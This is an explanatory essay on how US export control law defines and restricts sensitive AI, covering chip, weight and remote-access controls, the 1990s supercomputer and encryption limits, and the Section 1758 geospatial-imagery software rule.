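# How export rules define sensitive AI, and how the definitions change as models improve

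## How export control law decides what is restricted

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Governments use them mainly to keep a military lead and to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Much of what they cover is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Almost all of artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use, since the processor that trains a translation system can also train one that breaks into computer networks. To restrict any of it, officials must first describe it precisely enough for an exporter to tell whether a shipment is covered.

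The United States has written the most detailed export rules for AI, based on a statute that Congress passed in 2018, the Export Control Reform Act. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, discuss the act alongside the Arms Export Control Act, which governs weapons, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict trade after declaring a national emergency. Under the 2018 act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules on dual-use exports, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

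The Export Administration Regulations are older than the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The earlier statute, passed in 1979, had lapsed for most of the two decades before 2018, and presidents kept the regulations in force through an emergency declaration that they renewed every year. The law firm Akin Gump, in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, describes the new law as essentially a codification of what the Bureau of Industry and Security already did.

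Several of the act's definitions, set out in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), are important for AI. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology. "Technology" includes information, tangible or not, that is necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Congress also directed the government to use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. It recognised that controls generally work less well when one country applies them alone to widely available goods, and it told the Commerce Department to set up a process for judging foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get enough of a comparable item from a supplier outside the control.

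According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to everything located in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world. They also apply to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (10% or 25% of the value for most goods, depending on the destination). Finally, they apply to some goods that foreign factories make with US technology, including AI chips made in Taiwan.

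Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead with a transaction subject to the EAR without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. Five facts determine whether they do: what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and what else the exporter is doing to support the project, such as financing it.

### List entries, end-use controls and letters

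BIS can impose a licence requirement in three ways: by describing an item on a list, by describing a use or a customer, or by writing to one company.

The Commerce Control List is a catalogue of technical descriptions. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Its first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and its letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). ECCN 3A090 covers AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls on advanced computing chips that the bureau had first imposed in October 2022. An exporter finds the entry that fits the product, notes the reason for control, and looks up that reason and the destination on a chart. An item that fits no entry is labelled EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence. The exporter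 can do nearly all of this from a data sheet, knowing little about the buyer's plans.

An end-use control requires a licence because of who will use an item or for what, even if the item itself is ordinary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, in the text of February 2025, requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced ones. This includes EAR99 goods, so a pump or a length of cable that needs no licence for other factories can need one for that plant. If the exporter knows that a plant makes chips but cannot find out how advanced they are, a narrower range of electronics items still needs a licence. Other end-use controls name the customer. BIS keeps an Entity List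 of foreign companies and organisations to which exporters may not ship specified items without permission. End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows or can find out, which is harder to check than a chip's speed.

The "is-informed" letter is the quickest of the three. BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for stated transactions, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Congress wrote this power into the 2018 act, and individual sections of the EAR repeat it for particular risks. The section on supercomputers and chip plants allows BIS to use it when it sees an unacceptable risk that an export to a certain user will be put to one of the restricted uses. An official may give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. Several of these provisions require a company to halt a shipment already in transit until it has a licence.

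Such letters are confidential, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so other exporters may not know that one exists. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling an equivalent product until BIS writes to it too or turns the original letter into a general rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used this type of letter against two AI models made by the US developer Anthropic.

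The act gives BIS a separate power over "emerging and foundational" technologies, which it can use to add new kinds of items to the list.

### Licences, exceptions and country groups

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction or set of transactions. It often carries conditions, and BIS can suspend or revoke it. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the transaction meets the exception's terms. Exceptions mostly lift requirements that come from the control list and rarely lift end-use controls. In the section of the regulations on supercomputers and chip plants, exceptions are available only for the prohibitions on chipmaking equipment and on some advanced computing items.

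When a company does have to apply for a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the presumption officials start from. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, which in practice can come close to a ban. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless there is a strong reason to refuse, and under case-by-case review there is no default. The same section sets a presumption of denial for most applications involving China, a presumption of approval for many users with headquarters in the United States or in favoured countries, and case-by-case review for some less powerful chips. Case-by-case review also applies where a foreign product not covered by the control does the same job, so foreign availability affects individual licensing decisions as well as policy. BIS can therefore make a control much stricter or looser by changing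 the presumption, without changing the description of the item.

"Involving China" is shorthand for a country group. The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered groups, and one country can belong to several. AI rules repeatedly use group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Groups* bases D:5 on the State Department's list of embargoed countries, which prevails if the two differ, so a diplomatic decision about weapons sales can change who may buy an AI chip. D:5 includes Russia, North Korea and China, and for export control purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chip rules usually name Macau alongside D:5.

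Many of these rules apply to companies as well as places. They cover a firm if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country, so a Chinese cloud provider can fall under them when it builds a data centre in a third country.

An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer who is a foreign person, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, don't count as foreign persons under this rule. The rule covers technology and source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine runs. A deemed export requires a "release", which can be an inspection that reveals the technology or a spoken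 or written exchange. AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, so a control on a model's inner workings would affect what they can share with some of their own staff.

### Chips, weights, access and answers

Regulators can control at least four things in an AI system. Chips, the most familiar, are physical goods that someone has to make, ship and install. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has a copy, the model's design and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

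When someone uses a running model over the internet, the developer's machines do the computing and send back an answer. The user never receives the weights, and lawyers disagree about whether anything has been exported. The answer itself can also count as "technology" in the legal sense if it contains information necessary for making a controlled item.

A control on one of these does little to restrict the others. A company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on the same chip in another country. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a series of BIS advisory opinions dating back to 2009 treats cloud services as an item that cannot be controlled. In 2026, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that would add remote access to the 2018 act.

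Rules for models often rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers write it as a power of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A single chip performing a thousand trillion (10^15) operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, while 50,000 such chips running continuously would need a little over three weeks. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, from the number of chips and the time it plans to run them. However, training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

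An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 and which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and US government testers found it well behind the best closed models at writing working cyberattacks, though ahead of earlier open ones. Once weights are on the internet, nobody can recall the copies. Under US law, unclassified software or technology that is available to the public, with no restriction on passing it on, counts as "published" and falls outside the EAR, with exceptions such as some encryption software and files for making guns. On its face, this frees an open-weight model from controls that would apply to the same weights on a private server.

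In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the replies. The new model gains some of the original's abilities at a lower cost. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. A rule that covers only model weights does not restrict distillation, because the developer never accesses the original's weights. Training the new model can also take far less compute than training the original.

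On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the term in November, when its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) referred to AI chips and servers as "SI" chips and servers. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. The day after the order was signed, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

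### Fixed descriptions and improving technology

A legal description of a restricted technology can become inaccurate because its wording stays fixed while the technology improves. A limit on computing speed that once covered only a few exceptional machines eventually covers ordinary office computers. A limit on training compute can become outdated in two ways at the same time. As developers spend more, routine models exceed the limit, and as training methods improve, a model below it can match an older one above it. An order that names a specific model remains clear but may not apply to that model's successor.

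End-use controls should go out of date more slowly, because a military customer is still a military customer when chips improve. Even so, BIS amended its section on supercomputers and chip plants in April 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. When it issued a further end-use control in November 2026, BIS said that advances in cloud computing had made it easier to use US chips from abroad without importing them. The way customers obtained computing power had changed, and a rule about shipments no longer covered it.

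In the 2018 act, Congress called for an efficient process to update the controls regularly, and for a system that is transparent and predictable yet flexible enough to meet new threats. These aims conflict. Companies can plan around a published figure, but it becomes outdated. The government can use a confidential letter to respond to a model released last week, but nobody outside the company that receives it can plan around it. Under the act, updating includes removing items as well as adding them, and updates to computer controls in the 1990s were mainly removals.

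## Supercomputers and encryption: two limits that were loosened

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a stated speed and of encryption products above a stated key length. Over about ten years it raised the speed limit almost a thousandfold. It left the key-length limit in the regulations, but by 2000 it had made exceptions for most commercial products.

### The MTOPS limit

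Export rules measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the figure from the design of a machine's processors. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), explained that a higher figure meant more raw speed in principle but did not show how fast a machine would run a given program. A computer with several processors scored a little less than the total of their individual scores. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gave manufacturers' estimates of 1,283 MTOPS for one Intel Pentium III Xeon chip and 8,983 for a computer with eight of them.

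In 1992 the Commerce Department drew the line for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the line to 2,000. Chief executives from an alliance of 13 computer companies had spent six weeks lobbying in Washington, and HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported that the industry got exactly the figures it had asked for. Japan, which coordinated its supercomputer exports with the United States, objected and went only as far as 1,500. The US rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), replaced the 195 figure, and McLoughlin and Fergusson give the new one as 1,500. (The Bureau of Export Administration later became the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

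In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could ship computers of any speed to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS to Tier 2. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian buyers. The government essentially prohibited exports to Tier 4 countries such as Iran and Iraq.

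These levels rested largely on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. Its researchers concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available and impossible to control by 1997. They reasoned that once a model had been on open sale for two years, its maker could lose track of where the machines went. GAO found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. It also found that officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to the study, computers of up to 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. The levels still cut the number of computer export licences the government issued from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

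The limits for Tier 3 changed five more times by 2002. McLoughlin and Fergusson list the changes. Three of the Bureau of Export Administration's rules, issued in 1999, in March 2000 and as *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), give the figures for those years.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (before the tiers) | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
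| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

### Congress demands reasons

Soon after the 1996 change, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress tightened the system in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to check on the machines after delivery.

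The act required the president to send Congress a report on each increase, but it did not require a vote. The report had to cover how far comparable computers were available from other countries, what military uses the newly freed machines could have, and how those uses would affect US national security. A new notification level took effect only 180 days after the report, and Congress later cut that wait to 60 days (Commerce Department, *High Performance Computers*, 2002).

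### Desktop computers cross the line

By 1999 the 2,000 MTOPS level was about to cover consumer goods. In *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (White House, 1999), Podesta said that by autumn people would be able to buy a laptop above that level by mail order for a few thousand dollars. Daley showed a PlayStation console and said that it too would fall under the controls unless the rules changed. Podesta estimated that keeping the old limits would cost US companies nearly $4 billion in sales over four years. In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (1999) argued that an inexpensive desktop could now do the work of a supercomputer that had once filled a room. The computer industry had itself proposed the new civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS, according to The New York Times (1999).

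Single chips had passed 2,000 MTOPS by October. GAO collected manufacturers' estimates of 2,130 for AMD's Athlon and 2,469 for Motorola's G4. Apple sold the G4 in its Power Mac desktop, which it marketed as a "supercomputer". A civilian customer in a Tier 3 country could buy one unless an agency objected within ten days, and only military customers needed a licence from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* overstates these restrictions by repeating the popular story that the Pentagon banned sales of the machine in 50 countries.

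A fixed performance limit does not last long. If chip performance doubles every 18 months, a chip that scores P needs log₂(L/P) doublings to reach a limit L, which takes 18 × log₂(L/P) months. In October 1999 a 733-megahertz Pentium III, an ordinary desktop chip, scored 1,710 MTOPS. To reach the 1996 civilian limit of 7,000, it had to become about 4.1 times faster, which takes just over two doublings, or about three years. Quadrupling the limit to 28,000 would have delayed the crossing by only another three years, because each doubling of the limit adds 18 months. Manufacturers could also pass the limit immediately by putting more chips in one computer, and the eight-chip Xeon computer was already above 7,000.

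The real limit rose much faster than this. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years, or a doubling about every ten months. A limit that started at 195 MTOPS and doubled every 18 months would have reached about 8,000 after eight years, not 190,000. The difference arose partly because officials had at first based the limit on single machines that few companies could build, but by 2000 were basing it on the business servers that manufacturers expected to sell in the next few months. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS, for instance, was just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer that the industry expected to sell widely in early 2001.

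### A limit based on availability

A limit on computer exports makes sense only if some important military problems are hard to solve without fast computers, some countries of concern have the skill to use such computers for those problems, and the machines have features that make control practical. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) set out these premises in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy at the Close*.

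By 1999 the administration was basing its limits almost entirely on the last of these. Its report to Congress concluded that however low the limit was set, computers below it would still have significant military uses. At the White House briefing, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, gave the example of the stealth fighter, which engineers had designed on machines equivalent to about 100 MTOPS. A slower computer takes longer to finish the same work. Officials therefore asked which computers they could still track. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* states the resulting principle, which is to set the limit just above what buyers of concern can already get from non-US sources.

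GAO objected repeatedly that the law required more and that the evidence on availability was weak. In 1998 it found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated the overseas market, and that Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had controls similar to the American ones. The report that justified the August 2000 increase discussed 22 military applications, while a government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of those ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the change freed for civilian buyers.

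The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 rested on the weakest evidence. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. Commerce officials did not formally study foreign availability because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

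GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) also criticized the limit itself, calling the system "ineffective" because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Clusters of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. This is strong evidence that the limit no longer capped raw computing power, but it doesn't show that the controls achieved nothing. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine.

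One proposal was to replace the fixed number with a ranking, so that any computer fast enough for the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful systems, would need a licence. The limit would then have risen without anyone amending it. Hamre said in 1999 that the national security agencies had opposed automatic indexing because they wanted people to judge each change, about every six months.

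### Adjusted Peak Performance

The government dropped MTOPS in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips by then performed in large quantities to process sound and video. Counting these operations could overstate a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The formula also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for national security.

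The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the peak rate of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3, and gives the result in weighted teraflops (WT), or weighted trillions of operations per second. The weights were a rough estimate of how efficiently each design ran real programs. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a limit of 0.75 WT. A computer with non-vector processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence, while a vector machine reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion.

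The change loosened the control as well as refining it. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that 28 of the 29 computers licensed since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence for countries such as China, India and Russia. GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over other figures. The new limit also became outdated, and the Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2009 to raise it, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security used performance limits again, this time for AI chips.

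Officials did not loosen every computer control. The Tier 4 limit stayed at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, and the 2006 rule only converted it to 0.00001 WT. The limit was part of a near-total embargo, so the spread of faster computers gave officials no reason to raise it. Sales to weapons programmes still needed a licence whatever the machine's speed. In January 2003 the government replaced part of a speed limit with an end-use control. It stopped requiring licences for general-purpose microprocessors sent to most destinations, but began requiring them for military users in China, Russia and some other countries.

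### Encryption and key length

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and an attacker who knows the method can try every possible key until one works. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 65,536 times as many.

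Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption as a weapon, through the US Munitions List. In 1992 it agreed to let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys under the Commerce Department's easier rules after a quick review. US companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit keys at home and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

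As computers got faster, the MTOPS limit caught more products, while the key-length limit continued to permit the same products, which protected their users less each year. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an attacker with a constant budget can break keys one bit longer every 18 months, and needs 24 years to get from 40 bits to 56. Attackers could also spend more. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 workstations. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

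President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the EAR with Executive Order 13026 of November 1996, and the Commerce Department's rule followed on 30 December. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key with legal permission. In contrast to computer policy, Clinton declared in the order that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, so an exporter could not defeat the control by pointing to a foreign rival.

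Foreign products nevertheless weakened the policy. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), by Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. US software companies argued that they were losing customers to foreign suppliers, and banks and online shops needed strong encryption to do business across borders. In December 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed longer keys for some industries, including banking and insurance.

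### The *Bernstein* case and the 2000 rule

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that source code is speech and that the government could not make him ask permission before publishing it. The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it, since a computer could turn the code into a working encryption device.

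A federal district court in California agreed with Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997, after the controls had moved to the EAR. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely to one another, and that the code is still expression even though it can be run. It objected above all to the licensing system, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no review by a court. The dissenting judge considered source code mainly a working tool. The majority limited its decision to encryption source code and did not hold that all software is speech.

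The decision never became a lasting precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The district court dismissed the suit in 2003. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the encryption controls violated the amendment. Lawyers now dispute whether the same reasoning extends to model weights.

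The Commerce Department published its new rule on 14 January 2000. After a one-time technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to businesses and individuals in every country except the seven that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post public source code on the internet after sending the government a copy or the web address. The White House had announced the main changes two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its decision, so the lawsuit was one pressure among several. It probably had the most influence on how the rule treated source code.

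Exports to the seven countries still needed a licence, and so did many sales of specialised products to foreign governments. The main control-list entry for encryption, ECCN 5A002, still covers symmetric encryption (which uses one key to scramble and unscramble data) with keys longer than 56 bits. Nearly all modern encryption exceeds that length and is exported lawfully under the exceptions.

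## Rules that name a function: US image-analysis software and China's technology catalogue

Export rules in the 1990s set limits on computing speed and key length, and ordinary products passed those limits within a few years. A rule can instead describe what a system does, such as finding vehicles in satellite photographs or recommending videos. This kind of functional definition has no numerical limit for faster chips to exceed, but it works only if officials choose the right task and describe it in words that still fit when engineers change their methods. In 2020 the United States and China each applied functional definitions to AI software. The US control covered one narrow kind of program and lasted three years. The Chinese entries are much broader and remained in place through later revisions.

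### Section 1758

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, directs the president to lead a continuing search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already on the main control lists. The act defines neither term, as BIS officials Gonzalez and Koren point out in *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*. Officials treated emerging technologies as those too new for the existing lists, and foundational ones as mature technologies that might need stricter controls. BIS later dropped the distinction and now calls them all "Section 1758 technologies", according to Torres Trade Law.

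Several departments take part in the search, using both public and classified information. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would slow its spread abroad. They must also let the public comment.

After the departments identify a technology, the Commerce Department must control it. It must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, which covers China. It can do this by publishing a regulation or setting an interim control, for instance by telling one person that an export needs a licence. The department cited its power to set interim controls in its June 2026 letter about two Anthropic models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

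Under one of the section's exceptions, the department need not require a licence when a US company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, which describes much commercial AI software. The State Department must also propose each identified technology to the international groups that coordinate export controls. If a group has not agreed to control it after three years, US officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping a unilateral US control.

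### The 2018 notice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by asking the public for advice. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories in which it hoped to find specific technologies to control. One category was AI and machine learning, with 11 examples. Some were methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and others were functions, such as recognising objects, translating languages and playing games. The list also included AI chips and cloud services. BIS said it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research, which the Export Administration Regulations do not control if researchers intend to publish it.

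Companies, universities and other groups sent 246 responses, many of them objecting to how broad the categories were. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, asked BIS to leave AI out, pointing out that companies had used expert systems since at least the 1980s and that research on natural language processing dated from the 1950s. Schwarber (2019) reports in *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* that IBM supported new controls on a narrow list of technologies but wanted them to focus on specific, non-commercial applications. The National Venture Capital Association worried about deemed exports, because small start-ups often hire foreign engineers and would need licences to let them work.

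In the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Review of Controls* (2019), five university associations proposed their own definition of an emerging technology, with four conditions. The technology would have to be required for developing identifiable weapons, intelligence or terrorist applications, and give the United States a specific military or intelligence advantage. It could not be available or under development abroad, and no existing multilateral control could cover it. The third condition would have excluded nearly all of AI, since researchers in many countries were working on every AI field in the notice.

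The associations also urged BIS never to define an item by whether it was "capable for use with" something sensitive. An exporter may not know every military use of a product, and many ordinary components could be part of a weapon. The associations preferred the EAR's established terms, which tie a control to what is "required" for a particular purpose.

Jason Matheny, then director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, doubted that any definition of AI software would work well. *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (Matheny, 2019) argued that it was impractical to list all the algorithms, model designs, weights and datasets that make up AI. A vague rule would lead careful researchers to share less than the law allowed and let unscrupulous ones exploit the ambiguity. Software is also easy to steal or send secretly. Matheny did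 support controls on some narrowly described products, such as tools for automated censorship and mass surveillance, and thought that chipmaking equipment was a better target because only a few firms could produce it. He advised against controls on AI chips, but BIS imposed them in October 2022.

### Few controls, almost none on AI

BIS never turned the 11 AI examples into a set of controls. The first items it described as emerging technologies, published in June 2020, were 24 chemicals, pathogens, toxins and related pieces of equipment. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a study for a congressional commission on China, shows that these items had little connection with the categories in BIS's notice. They came from work already under way with other governments. An expert committee that was supposed to help identify new technologies did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020.

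The delay also affected the screening of foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign purchases of US companies on security grounds, requires investors to notify it of certain deals involving "critical technologies". These include any technology identified under section 1758. American AI start-ups attracted just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and Rafaelof argues that investors would probably have had to notify the committee of some of those deals if sensitive AI had been clearly defined.

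Part of the problem was that the agencies responsible had too few technical staff to identify effective new policies, according to NSCAI (2021), the report of a national commission on AI and security. The commission favoured coordination with allies and selective controls on AI, aimed at points in the supply chain where other countries had few alternatives.

Later additions came mostly through agreements with allies. In December 2021, for example, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that had coordinated the computer limits, agreed to control four technologies that BIS said met the criteria of section 1758. According to ST&R's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, these were two semiconductor materials, software for designing an advanced type of transistor, and technology for gas turbine engines. In a presentation from late 2024 or 2025,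 Gonzalez and Koren count 47 controls under section 1758, 46 of them multilateral. The only unilateral one expired in January 2023, the same month as the control on software for analysing satellite images.

In June 2026 BIS tried again, sending the White House an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls" for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB*, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda described the rule only as making changes based on section 1758.

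### The geospatial software rule

On 6 January 2020 BIS imposed a licence requirement on certain software for analysing geospatial images (pictures tied to places on the Earth's surface). The law firm Akin Gump called it the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software. It covered programs that train a deep convolutional neural network, a model that learns to recognise patterns by passing many small filters over an image. It also covered the analysis of point clouds, sets of measured points that represent a surface in three dimensions.

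The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a program to have all four of these features:

1. It has a graphical interface that lets a user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, and extract positive and negative samples. A positive sample shows the object of interest, and a negative sample does not.
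2. It reduces differences among the positive samples by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation. Two photographs of the same type of truck then look more alike, even if the trucks face different directions.
3. It uses both sets of samples to train the network to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its "rotational pattern" with patterns in the samples.

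An analyst could use such a program to mark a few hundred missile launchers and then search thousands of images for more. But because the definition required every feature, a developer could avoid the rule by removing any one of them. A program that took typed commands instead of offering a graphical interface lacked the first feature. A program that only ran a network trained elsewhere lacked the third, even if it found missile launchers more accurately than the controlled software. The rule also set no minimum accuracy, so it could cover a poor detector.

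The software also had to be "specially designed" for this purpose. Under the EAR, that term generally excludes software developed for general use. The control did not cover the technology needed to develop the software, or services that used it.

Even so, its reach was uncertain because BIS did not define several of its terms. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) asked whether "geospatial" covered only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or also laser scans from cars, footage from rooftop security cameras and phone panoramas with location data. If "rotational pattern" meant only that the software could recognise an object from different angles, many ordinary image-recognition programs might have that feature.

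Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence, and officials reviewed applications case by case. The only other exception was for certain exports on behalf of the US government. Akin Gump noted that, under the deemed export rule, a US employer could need a licence to show a foreign employee on a work visa source code that the employee had written.

### Category 0Y521 and the end of the control

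BIS placed the software under a temporary classification, 0Y521, which it had created in 2012 for sensitive items that the control list did not yet describe. The 0 refers to the list's miscellaneous category, and the Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item. The letter for software is D, so the classification became 0D521. The 5 marks a control that the United States applies alone.

An item can stay in the category for one year. BIS can extend the control twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed an equivalent control to the relevant international group. After three years, BIS can extend it further only if the under secretary in charge of the agency determines that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. Without that determination or a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99, like any other unlisted item.

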